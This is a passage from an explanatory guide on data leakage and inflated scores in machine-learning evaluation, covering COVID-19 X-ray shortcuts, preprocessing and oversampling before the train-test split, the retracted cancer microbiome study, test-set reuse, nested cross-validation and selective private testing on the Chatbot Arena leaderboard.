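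DeGrave, Janizek and Lee at the University of Washington investigated such models in 2021. Developers had mostly published instructions for building their models instead of the trained models themselves, so the team built a representative model and audited hundreds of variations of it. Performance fell by half on X-rays from sources not used in training, according to the university's Allen School of computer science (2021).

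A fall like this could come from harder images, so the team also looked for what the models were using. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* describes three methods. First, the team mapped the image areas that most influenced a prediction, which were sometimes the lungs but sometimes text, arrows or the corners of the image. Second, they used another kind of network to make negative images look positive and positive images look negative, and the altered images typically fooled the original models. Third, they swapped the written markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and found that the predictions depended on them. The swap is the most direct evidence that the models used something other than the lungs, because it left the lungs unchanged.

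The results depended heavily on the data and little on the model's design. The researchers recommend that each hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases, so that signs of which hospital a case came from no longer give away the diagnosis.

Some shortcuts are invisible to a person looking at the images. *Training certified detectors to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors that each detect one irrelevant property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detector can tell positive from negative cases with an AUC clearly different from 0.5, the data set contains that shortcut. The test found both shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals.

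Models can perform much worse than their original scores suggested once researchers remove the shortcuts. *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* reports that neural networks detected fewer than 70% of infections when the images all came from one realistic source and the researchers masked everything outside the lungs.

### Checking the inputs

The first check is to write down when each value becomes known. The table below is an example for a sepsis model that makes a prediction at 14:00 and is supposed to warn doctors before they suspect anything.

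| Input | When its value becomes known | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Age | On admission | Keep |
| Heart rate at 13:50 | 13:50 | Keep |
| White cell count from blood drawn at 12:30 | 13:40, when the laboratory reports | Keep |
| White cell count from blood drawn at 13:30 | 14:40 | Drop |
| Ward | On admission, then overwritten at each transfer | Take the 14:00 value from the transfer log |
| Order for a blood culture at 13:30 | 13:30 | Drop, because it records a doctor's suspicion |
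| Billing code for sepsis | After discharge | Drop |

Guts suggests asking of every column whether it will exist at prediction time and what values it can have then. The second question catches fields that exist from the start but stay blank until the outcome occurs. For example, living patients' records also have a "date of death" column, and a model can learn a great deal from whether it is empty.

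The next step is to score each input alone. For a numeric input, the developer can compute the AUC from the raw values. For a yes/no input, the AUC is the average of the share of positive cases that have it and the share of negative cases that lack it. Of the sepsis patients in Kamran and colleagues' study, 76% had an order for antibiotics at some point. If 10% of the other patients had one too, that single column would have an AUC of (0.76 + 0.90) / 2, or 0.83, as high as the top of the range Epic first reported for its whole model. The developer can also score whether each field is filled in, since staff may order a test only for patients they are worried about.

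A high score is a reason to investigate a column, but it doesn't prove leakage, because some legitimate inputs predict the outcome very well. Columns with low scores can also leak the answer when combined. For example, if the outcome is whether a customer withdraws money this month, the opening and closing balances may each predict little, but subtracting one from the other gives the answer.

The removal check can catch such combinations. The developer drops the strongest inputs, fits the model again and sees how far the score falls. Related inputs should be removed together, because a model without the antibiotic order can use the blood culture instead. A large fall shows only that the model depended on those inputs, so someone who knows the subject has to decide whether it should have. If the fall is small, the developer can leave out a doubtful group without lowering the score much. Kamran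 and colleagues' simple model used no orders, yet before the sepsis criteria were met, its AUC was 0.60, compared with 0.62 for Epic's model.

For images, the equivalent is to cover the part that should matter. If a model still detects pneumonia with the lungs blacked out, it is using something else. Testing the finished model on images from another hospital can also reveal shortcuts, unless the same shortcuts work there.

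Much of what a developer needs to know is not in the data at all, so the last check is a conversation with the people who produce it:

- Who fills in this field, and what prompts them to do it?
- Can anyone change it later, and does the system keep the old value?
- Did the positive and negative cases come from the same places, machines and months?
- Why is this person in the data set, and would they be in it if the outcome had been different?

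A nurse may know that staff on one ward order a lactate test only when they already suspect sepsis, a practice that no column in the dataset records.

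## Preparing the data without using the test set

Before fitting a model, developers usually have to prepare the inputs by putting numbers on a common scale, filling in missing values, choosing which inputs to keep, turning categories into numbers and rebalancing rare classes. Each step relies on something estimated from the data, even if only an average, so it is part of building the model and should use only the training set. The test set stands in for future cases, and a patient who arrives next year cannot have contributed to the average used to scale blood pressure.

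| Step | What it learns from the data | What to do with a test case |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | The mean and spread of each input | Scale it with the training mean and spread |
| Filling in missing values | Typical values, or how inputs predict one another | Fill its gaps from training cases, without using its outcome |
| Selecting inputs | Which inputs go with the outcome | Keep the inputs chosen on the training set |
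| Target encoding | The average outcome in each category | Look up the training average for its category |
| Rebalancing | Where the rare cases lie | Leave it alone |

Steps that learn nothing from the data, such as converting pounds to kilograms, can come before the split.

With cross-validation, the training set changes from fold to fold, so the developer has to repeat the preparation each time. The wrong order looks like this:

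```
prepare = fit_preparation(all rows)
data = prepare(all rows)
for each fold:
    model = fit(data outside the fold)
    score model on data in the fold
```

The right order moves the first step inside the loop:

```
for each fold:
    training = rows outside the fold
    prepare = fit_preparation(training)
    model = fit(prepare(training))    # rebalance here, if at all
    score model on prepare(rows in the fold)
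```

The two versions differ by a few lines of code, and both run without errors. Scikit-learn's pipelines, which bundle the preparation with the model, produce the right order automatically. Other software makes the wrong order easier, and Moscovich notes that the user guide for LIBSVM, a widely used package, recommends scaling the entire data set first.

### Steps that ignore the outcome

Some experts allow an exception for steps that do not use the outcome. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, in *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009), say that cross-validation must cover the whole sequence of modelling steps. But they let a developer select, for example, the 1,000 inputs that vary most across all the cases before cross-validation, because a selection that ignores the outcome gives those inputs no unfair advantage.

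Moscovich disputes the exception for steps that don't use the outcome. If researchers include the test cases when selecting the inputs that vary most, they are more likely to keep an input on which a test case has an extreme value. The test cases then differ systematically from new cases, which played no part in the selection. Nobody knows how large the resulting bias usually is in practice, though it is probably much smaller than the bias from steps that do use the outcome. Of 20 articles with cross-validated predictions in *Science* over a year and a half, seven had applied a step of this kind to all the data first. The correct order adds only some computing time, so there is little reason to rely on the exception.

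### Selecting inputs before the split

Nobody defends using the outcomes of test cases to choose inputs. The same textbook has the standard demonstration of the error this causes. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman generated 50 cases in two equal classes, with 5,000 random inputs unrelated to the class, so any model's true error rate was 50%. They picked the 100 inputs most correlated with the class across all 50 cases, then cross-validated a model that copies the class of the most similar training case. The average cross-validated error was about 3%.

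The mistake is easy to miss because the cross-validation itself was done properly. With only 50 cases, the correlation between a random input and the class varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.14. The 100 chosen inputs are the strongest 2% of 5,000, so their correlations all exceed about 0.33 in absolute value and average roughly 0.37.

An input with a correlation of 0.37 predicts the right class in about 65% of cases. This is as true of the test cases as of the training cases, because all 50 cases were used to choose the input. Stanford University's *K-fold cross-validation* explains that the selected inputs have some correlation with the outcome in every fold. A majority vote of 100 such inputs would be right more than 99% of the time if the inputs were independent.

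If the developer instead picks the 100 inputs using only the training cases in each round, the chosen inputs fit those cases just as well by chance. But they point to the right class for only half of the held-out cases, so the vote's estimated error returns to about 50%.

Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, found the same error in cancer research. They used two well-known data sets, one with 62 colon samples and 2,000 genes and the other with 72 leukaemia samples and 7,129 genes. Earlier researchers had reported accuracy of 90% or more from two or three genes. Ambroise and McLachlan built a similar classifier by adding one gene at a time. With three genes, its cross-validated error was 6.5% on the colon data and zero on the leukaemia data. When they chose the genes again inside each fold, the errors rose to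 about 15% and 5%.

The genes therefore did carry information, though less than the earlier scores suggested. The scores were less inflated for leukaemia because its two types are easier to tell apart.

To see what selection could do with no real information, Ambroise and McLachlan shuffled the labels of the colon samples 20 times and used a different classifier, which starts with all the genes and discards the least useful. When they left gene selection out of cross-validation, the average error was close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with eight, but it was between 40% and 45% when they included it. Chance would give about the same error, since 40 of the 62 samples are tumours and guessing in those proportions is wrong 46% of the time.

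Selecting genes after splitting the data usually produces a different list in each fold, with at most a few genes in common with the list chosen on all the data. A low corrected error therefore does not show that any particular list is the right one.

### Target encoding

Models need numbers, so developers have to convert categories such as postcodes. Target encoding replaces each category with the average outcome of the cases in it. A lender might replace every postcode with the share of its borrowers who defaulted.

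If a postcode has c borrowers and the lender computes its default rate from all the data, each borrower's own outcome has a weight of 1/c in that rate. In a postcode with a single borrower, the encoded value is 1 if that person defaulted and 0 if not, which is the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

Larger categories leak less, but the leak adds up over many test cases. Suppose defaults are coin flips unrelated to postcode, so the true AUC is 0.5. With five borrowers per postcode, the encoded value averages 0.6 for borrowers who defaulted and 0.4 for those who did not, and that column alone has an AUC of about 0.75. With 50 borrowers per postcode, its AUC is still about 0.58. Some versions of target encoding pull the averages of small categories towards the overall average, which reduces the weight of a borrower's own outcome somewhat below 1/c but does not remove it.

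The remedy is to compute the averages on the training set and use them to encode the test cases. A postcode missing from the training set gets the overall training average. Each training row's outcome still contributes to its own encoded value, so the model can learn to rely on the column too much. That makes the model worse but does not inflate its test score. Developers can avoid it by dividing the training set into folds and encoding each fold with averages from the other folds.

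### Oversampling before the split

When one outcome is rare, a model may learn to ignore it. Many developers respond by oversampling, which means adding copies of the rare cases, or artificial cases that resemble them, until the classes are balanced. SMOTE, a popular method, creates an artificial case at a random point on the line between a rare case and one of its nearest neighbours in the same class.

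In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) first tried SMOTE on random numbers. They generated 10,000 cases with five inputs and labelled a random 10% of them positive. The AUC was 0.95 when they oversampled before splitting the data and 0.48 when they split first and oversampled only the training set.

Many researchers tried to predict premature birth from the electrical activity of the uterus, using the same public collection of 300 recordings, each from a different pregnancy, and reported nearly perfect results. Only 38 of the pregnancies ended in premature birth, so balancing the classes takes 224 artificial cases, about six for every real premature birth. If a developer adds them before splitting the data, the training set will almost certainly contain cases closely related to any premature birth in the test set. The test set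 will also contain artificial cases, so it will no longer have the real mix of patients.

Vandewiele and colleagues found 24 machine-learning studies of these recordings and suspected that 11 had oversampled before splitting the data into training and test sets. They rebuilt all 11, and where a paper left out a detail, they chose the option most favourable to its result. Six of the papers had reported an AUC for the whole collection of recordings.

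| Model and year of the study | Published AUC | Rebuilt, oversampling before the split | Rebuilt, oversampling after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, 2013 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| AdaBoost, 2015 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Random forest, 2015 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Support vector machine, 2016 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Neural network, 2016 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis, 2018 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 |

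When Vandewiele and colleagues split the data before oversampling, the AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.62 across all 11 rebuilt studies. They also tried 19 oversampling methods and tuned their settings, but the best result was 0.65. This is indirect evidence about what the original researchers did, since the rebuilt versions may differ from theirs in small ways. But small differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 0.3 or more, and Vandewiele and colleagues could get close to the published scores only by oversampling before the split.

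Oversampling only the training set still raised the AUC of the 11 models by between 0.02 and 0.11 compared with no oversampling.

### Predicting civil war

Filling in missing values, or imputation, can leak information in two ways. A method that estimates a country's missing income from similar countries may use test cases. Some methods also use the outcome column. If wars tend to break out in poor countries, such a method will fill in a lower income where a war broke out than where none did. The filled-in income then reveals something about the outcome. When more values are missing, the model can learn more from how they were filled in.

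Imputation caused the errors in three of the four faulty studies Kapoor and Narayanan found when they rechecked research on civil war. Political scientists had long used logistic regression, with inputs such as national income and type of government, to study why wars start. In the 2010s some switched to complex models such as random forests and reported that these predicted war far better, in some cases almost perfectly.

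Kapoor and Narayanan's search turned up 124 papers. They kept the 12 that focused on predicting civil war, tested their models on separate data and shared all their code and data. The four with errors had all appeared in top-ten journals in political science and international relations:

- Muchlinski and colleagues had imputed the training and test data together.
- Colaresi and Mahmood had incorrectly reused a data set with values already filled in.
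- Wang had made the same mistake.
- Kaufman and colleagues had used inputs that stood in for the outcome, which is target leakage.

After correction, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the four studies. In the fourth, by Wang, their lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. Yet political scientists had built the logistic regressions to explain past wars, not for prediction.

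Both kinds of model had trained and tested on the same faulty data, but the error did not affect them equally, because a complex model can pick up accidental patterns that a simple one cannot represent. Leakage can therefore make one model look better than another, as well as raise the scores of both.

Kapoor and Narayanan sent drafts to the researchers concerned and thank Muchlinski, Kaufman and Wang for quick and helpful responses. They do not accuse anyone of carelessness. On their Princeton University page, they write that readers could not have caught any of the four errors from the papers alone, and that Narayanan has had several such failures in his own work.

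### The cancer microbiome study

*Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (Poore, Kopylova and colleagues, 2020) reported that most major types of cancer have a characteristic mix of microbes, detectable in tumours and even in blood. The researchers had searched for microbial DNA in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive of genetic data from patients with 33 types of cancer. Most of their models were 95% to 100% accurate. The paper appeared in *Nature*, other researchers cited it more than 600 times, and it was key to founding a start-up, Micronoma.

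The team took the DNA fragments in each sample that had not matched the human genome and counted how many matched each of 1,993 genera of microbes. The samples came from several sequencing centres with different equipment, so the team normalised the counts to remove differences between centres. They then trained models on the normalised values.

*Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023) compared the counts before and after normalisation. One model that recognised a cancer of the adrenal gland gave the most weight to a genus called *Hepandensovirus*. None of the 79 samples of this cancer contained any fragments of it. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 had the identical value 3.078874655, while only 77 of the more than 17,000 other samples had a value that low. A model could find 90% of these cancers by checking for that number. Steven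 Salzberg, one of the critics, told Retraction Watch (*All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA*, 2024) that the genus is a shrimp virus that does not exist in humans.

To find out how serious the problem was, Gihawi and colleagues selected samples and genera for which every original count was zero. They replaced the zeros with their normalised values and ran the original team's code on the resulting table of 12,803 tumour samples and 66 genera. The original counts contained no information about cancer, so anything the models learned must have come from the normalisation. The models for 32 cancer types identified a median of 94% of the tumours of their target type and correctly rejected a median of 90% of the others. Fourteen of them performed at least as well as the published models.

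Gihawi and colleagues could not say exactly where the normalisation had gone wrong. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the tumor microbiome*, point to the uneven spread of cancers across sequencing centres. Ten types, including the adrenal cancer, came only from the University of North Carolina, and Washington University supplied just four types. Suppose the correction subtracts 0.2 from every sample from one centre. A column of zeros then becomes −0.2 for that centre's samples, and if the centre handled only a few cancers, the −0.2 narrows down the diagnosis.

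If that explanation is right, fitting the normalisation on the training set alone might not have helped, because the same correction for each centre would have marked the test samples in the same way. The centre would then be a shortcut, like the hospital markings on the COVID-19 X-rays, except that the preparation step added this shortcut to columns that had been empty.

Gihawi and colleagues found a second error. Many of the supposedly microbial fragments were human, and the reference collection of microbial genomes included drafts contaminated with human DNA. In bladder cancer samples, the original team had counted an average of 560,000 fragments of *Streptococcus* per sample, while Gihawi and colleagues counted 36.

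The original team defended its conclusions in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024), replying that the normalisation had never used cancer type as an input. They also trained models within each of seven sequencing centres, where raw and normalised counts gave equivalent AUCs from similar sets of microbes. A newer correction method designed for microbes gave similar results, and scores fell when they shuffled the labels. They found human DNA in only about 1% of their reference genomes, and objected that the critics had used a human genome published after the original study. They reported that cancer-specific signals remained after they cleaned the data with newer methods.

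The normalisation did not need to be given the cancer type if the sequencing centre already indicated it. Shuffling the labels also breaks the link between cancer type and centre, so scores would fall even if the models had relied on the centre. The comparison within centres is better evidence, because differences between centres cannot help a model there. But it does not explain how models could succeed on samples with no microbial counts at all. The original raw counts also still included the human fragments.

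*Nature* retracted the paper in June 2024, and all the authors agreed. The notice, which Retraction Watch quotes, says that expert reviewers considered the criticism and the authors' response and confirmed that some of the findings were affected, but it does not name a specific error. Rob Knight, who led the research, later said that the retraction was warranted but that the major conclusions were true, according to *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* in Becker's Hospital Review.

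By then, more than a dozen other studies had used the prepared data. A team that downloads normalised values cannot remove the error by splitting them correctly into training and test sets. In *Retraction Note*, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin (2025) withdrew their study of cancer prognosis after they reanalysed their data with an updated method and could not reproduce their results.

Some links between microbes and cancer are well established, such as human papillomavirus in cervical cancer, and Zhu and colleagues note that these hold up under stricter methods. But a much wider pattern of links looks doubtful. ecancer's *In extensive sequencing study scientists find few links between cancer and microbiome* describes a 2025 study of 5,734 samples from the same archive, which found no association with microbes for many of the 25 cancer types covered. Salzberg was one of the researchers, so the study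 is not independent of the original criticism.

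## Choosing a model without reusing the test set

Even a developer who splits and prepares the data correctly can report too high a score by testing several models on the same test data and reporting the best result. Each score may be unbiased, meaning that its average over many test sets would equal the model's true performance. But the model with the highest score is likely to have been lucky on this test set, so its score is too high on average.

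### How much luck adds

Suppose a developer tests 20 models on the same 1,000 cases, and each model has a true accuracy of 80%. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in one score, is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000), or about 1.26 percentage points. If the models' errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will on average be 1.87 standard errors above the true accuracy. The developer will then report an accuracy of about 82.4%, which is 2.4 points higher than the chosen model's accuracy on new cases.

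The table gives the expected inflation, in points, for other numbers of models and test cases, again assuming a true accuracy of 0.80 and independent errors.

| Models compared | 100 test cases | 1,000 test cases | 10,000 test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.7 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 7.5 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The inflation depends more on the size of the test set than on the number of models. Using ten times as many test cases cuts it by about two-thirds, while going from 20 models to 100 raises it by only about a third.

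The errors are rarely independent, because models trained on the same data tend to get the same cases wrong. An unusually easy test set raises all their scores together, which gives none of them an advantage. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, the 2.4 points become 1.2.

Inflation is also smaller when the models differ substantially in quality. If one of the 20 is far better than the rest, it will get the highest score on almost any test set, and that score will be close to unbiased.

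### Tuning, stopping, seeds and reporting

The most familiar way to make this mistake is to tune a model's settings on the test set. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured how much this inflates reported scores. They trained 36,000 models in batches of 30 with randomly chosen settings, then picked the best model in each batch twice, once by validation score and once by test score. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs, picking by test score raised the reported accuracy by only about 0.1 points. On MRPC, a much smaller set of sentence pairs, it added 1.0 to 1.6 points.

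In 48% of the CIFAR-10 comparisons, the two methods gave the same test score, nearly always because they had picked the same settings. On MRPC, the scores matched in 13% of comparisons. The ranking of the eight model types in each benchmark hardly changed. Fregonara and colleagues argue that researchers should feel free to tune on test data if they report it openly.

That argument works only if everyone in a comparison does the same. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that a model tuned on test data has an advantage over one tuned on validation data. Their random search also chose each new group of settings without using earlier scores, whereas people tuning by hand and many search programs do use them.

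Early stopping can cause the same problem. A neural network trains in rounds, and developers often save a version after each round and keep the best. If they judge 100 versions on the test set, they are choosing among 100 models, although the errors of neighbouring versions are strongly correlated. Lones recommends using separate validation data and stopping when the validation score starts to fall. But many public benchmarks withhold their test labels, so researchers often use the benchmark's validation set both to choose a version and to report its score. Fregonara and colleagues found this practice in the published code for several well-known models.

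A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as a neural network's starting parameters, so changing it gives a slightly different model. Fregonara and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by David Picard, who tried up to 10,000 seeds on image benchmarks. The scores varied little on average, but it was easy to find a seed that gave a much better or worse score than the rest.

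A developer can pick the best random seed when the claim is about one particular model, but not when it is about a training method. A company that will release a single model can train it with ten seeds, choose one on validation data and test that model once. A researcher who claims that a new training method reaches 95% is describing the results others will get, and reporting only the best seed would overstate them. The researcher should choose the seeds in advance and report the average and spread of the scores.

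Selection can also happen with only one model. Suppose a team measures a model with four metrics on six groups of patients and compares each of the 24 results with an older model's. If the two models are equally good and the comparisons are independent, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^24, or 71%. If the team's paper reports only a false alarm, readers will think the team had planned that comparison. The team can avoid this by writing down the main metric and group before scoring anything, and by reporting the other results too.

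### Nested cross-validation

Cross-validation has the same weakness when developers use it to choose settings and then report the score of the best settings. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, showed this with random numbers. Each data set had 40 cases, split equally between two classes, and each case had 6,000 inputs unrelated to its class, so every model's true error rate was 50%. They tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation. The best settings had an average estimated error of 37.8% for one and 41.7% for the other. In more than a fifth of the data sets, the estimate was over 20 percentage points too low.

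Varma and Simon had not selected inputs using all the data, so the bias came only from picking the setting with the lowest error. They calculate that if all the settings are equally good and each of k independent estimates has an even chance of being too low, the lowest estimate is too low with probability 1 − (1/2)^k, which is about 97% for five settings.

Nested cross-validation removes most of this bias by treating the choice of settings as part of training. With 20 settings and five folds, it works like this:

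1. Set one fifth of the data aside as the outer test fold.
2. Run an ordinary five-fold cross-validation of all 20 settings on the other four fifths, and pick the setting with the best average score.
3. Fit a model with that setting to the whole four fifths.
4. Score this model on the outer test fold, which has played no part in the choice.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for the other four outer folds, and average the five scores.
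6. To build the model that will go into use, run steps 2 and 3 on all the data. Report the average from step 5 as its estimated performance.

The drawback is computing time. Steps 1 to 5 fit 505 models, because each outer fold needs 100 for the search and one for the test. Step 6 fits another 101. Tuning without the outer loop would have needed only those 101, so the full procedure fits six times as many models.

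As with ordinary cross-validation, the average from step 5 measures how well the procedure performs, which here includes the search for settings. The search may well select different settings across the five outer folds. Lones warns against keeping the model that scored best on its own fold, because that fold may have been the easiest. Selection bias also returns if a developer runs nested cross-validation separately for a random forest and a neural network and reports the higher average. Choosing between them in step 2, along with the other settings, avoids this.

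When Varma and Simon used nested cross-validation on random data, the average estimated error was 54.2%, slightly above the true 50%. On data with some real signal, it was 35.3%, against a true error of 32.0%. They attribute both gaps to training on 39 cases instead of 40, but that can't explain the first, because a smaller training set can't make a model worse than chance on random data. A more likely cause is that they left out one case at a time. When two classes are the same size, removing a case from one leaves the other in the majority, which pushes the model towards predicting the wrong class for the removed case. Larger outer folds that keep the classes in proportion avoid this.

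The procedure is older than its name. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* points out that the statistician Stone had already described it, and credits Varma and Simon with showing how large the bias can be in practice.

Nested cross-validation corrects the reported score, but it does not prevent a bad choice of settings. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* summarizes Cawley and Talbot (2010) as showing that searching through many settings overfits the score used to choose among them. A long search can therefore end with a setting that looks better on the validation data but does worse on new cases. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined data from several large tuning studies and found no such effect in about 60% of the runs.

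### Test sets for one use or many

With enough data, a single-use test set is simpler. But if a disappointing score leads the developer to change the model and test it again, the test set has become a validation set, and its next score will be subject to selection. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, suggests that organisers of repeated challenges keep several test sets. After each round, they can use the old test set for validation and open a fresh one.

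Using earlier scores to design the next model can inflate a score far more than picking the best of a fixed list of models. Suppose a test set has 1,000 yes/no questions and someone submits 100 sets of random answers. The best set should score about 54%. If the person then reverses every answer in the sets that scored below half and takes a majority vote of all 100 sets on each question, the vote will score about 60% on this test set but still only 50% on new questions. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes this kind of attack, in which the inflation grows with the square root of the number of submissions divided by the number of test cases.

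Dwork and colleagues (2015) designed a reusable holdout to limit such damage. The analyst never sees the holdout data but can ask a program questions about it, such as how accurate a new model is. The program computes the answer on both the training data and the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training figure, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. The program stops answering when the budget runs out. For example, if a model has 85% accuracy on the training data and 84% on the holdout, the program returns 85%. If the figures are 95% and 80%, it might return 81%.

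The analyst can therefore ask a great many questions, as long as few of them expose overfitting. Another method, by Blum and Hardt, limits what a leaderboard reveals by showing a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin. Both methods have mathematical guarantees, but *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes that the ordinary holdout is still widely used.

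### The dispute over reused benchmarks

Researchers have reported hundreds of results on the same public test sets, so in theory these scores could be badly inflated. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), Dwork and colleagues saw clear evidence of this in Kaggle, a website that runs prediction contests. Entrants see their scores on one hidden test set during the contest, and Kaggle decides the final result on another. The paper mentioned contests in which the final scores were much lower than the scores shown during the contest.

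In the best-known test, reported in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two image recognition datasets, CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet. They took images from the original sources and followed the original instructions for selecting and labelling them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

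Such a drop could come from chance, overfitting to the old test set, or a difference between the old and new images. Random variation was too small to explain it, since the new ImageNet set had 10,000 images and a margin of error of at most about one percentage point.

To separate the other two explanations, Recht and colleagues compared models from different years. Later models followed more tuning on the old test set, so they should have lost more accuracy if that tuning had caused the drop, but they lost slightly less. Each point gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and the models' ranking stayed almost the same. When the team built a test set from only the easiest new images, the models scored almost as well as on the original. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that reuse was an "unlikely explanation".

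Later papers sometimes cite the result to support the opposite conclusion. *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, for example, presents the ImageNet drop as evidence that years of test-set reuse had inflated the original scores.

The comparison across years cannot rule out a small amount of overfitting that affected all the models equally. But test-set reuse is also unlikely to have caused an 11-point drop, given how little selection would inflate the scores. Most researchers report results on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. On that many images, the best of 1,000 models that each had a true accuracy of 80% and made independent errors would score only about 0.6 points too high. A deliberate attack on the test set could inflate the score more, but people trying to build better models don't do that.

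Kaggle allows a cleaner test, because its two hidden test sets can come from the same pool of data. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared the scores on both sets in about a hundred contests and, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), found little evidence of substantial overfitting. This is stronger evidence than the individual contests cited in 2014. It applies best to classification. Fregonara and colleagues cite a review suggesting that overfitting may be worse when models predict a number.

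Researchers have proposed two reasons why reuse does so little harm. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) attributes it to models making similar predictions, so that a thousand submissions amount to far fewer independent tries. The other reason is that many benchmarks have many classes, which makes it harder to learn the right answers from scores alone. A team with 100 test patients and two possible diagnoses can't rely on either effect.

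### Private testing on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the time. Nobody can memorise the questions in advance, but a developer can still get an inflated rating by testing many versions and publishing only the one that scores best.

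On April 5, 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model that anyone could download. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reported a Chatbot Arena rating of 1417, which put it in second place, but attributed the rating to an "experimental chat version" rather than the version people could download. LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version had been customised to appeal to voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). The public version ranked 32nd when it was added to the site, according to a post quoted in Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

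Luck in the voting cannot explain most of that fall, because the two versions were different models. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta responded by saying it experiments with many versions, and notes that the site's rules did not forbid customised ones. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on test sets.

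Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged* gives a fuller quotation, in which he says the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". If one version scores 80 on mathematics and 70 on coding, and another scores 72 and 78, a developer who reports 80 and 78 is reporting a pair of scores that neither version achieved. LeCun's remark fits what happened on Chatbot Arena, but it is not a first-hand account. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* notes that he had recently said he had had almost nothing to do with the company's language models since the first Llama.

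Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025, and academic laboratories tested none. Developers could withhold the scores of versions they did not release. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard.

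To see how much ratings could differ by chance, they submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two entries were rated 1069 and 1052, and four other models had ratings between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1097 and 1059.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error for the identical models overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer exploits this noise by choosing the highest of many ratings. The margins were about ±21 points, which means a standard error of about 11. If a developer tested 27 equally good versions this way, we would expect the highest rating to be roughly 20 points too high.

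The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues say in one place that their simulation showed a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, and in another that it showed about 50 points from 20. LMArena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, which is compatible with the 20 points above because more votes make each rating less noisy.

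LMArena also said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that helping developers find their best model was good. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to cap the number each developer can test at once. The site's first response disappointed Willison because it stressed that the site publishes only the score of the released model. A developer can still use the scores of its private versions to choose which model to release.

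The operators' best argument is that voting continues after release, and the earlier selection does not bias the new votes. If a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, the operators planned to label the released model's rating "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. New votes dilute the bias but do not remove it while the old ones still count. If a model has 3,000 votes from private testing and gets 3,000 more after release, about half the bias remains. Counting only the votes cast after the developer has chosen a version would remove it.

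## Which of these errors add most to a score

Some of these errors can make a useless model look excellent, while others barely change the score. Someone with little time to check an evaluation should start with the errors that add most. Two studies from 2026 help identify them. Each ran the same kinds of model on the same data with and without one error at a time, and recorded the difference in AUC.

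### Two controlled comparisons

*Which leakage types actually matter?* (Roth, 2026) summarises experiments on 2,047 public data sets. All the data were tabular (rows and columns, not images or free text), and all the outcomes were yes or no. Roth looked for effects in one half of the data sets and confirmed them in the other. The test of time order on currency prices, described earlier, belongs to the same project.

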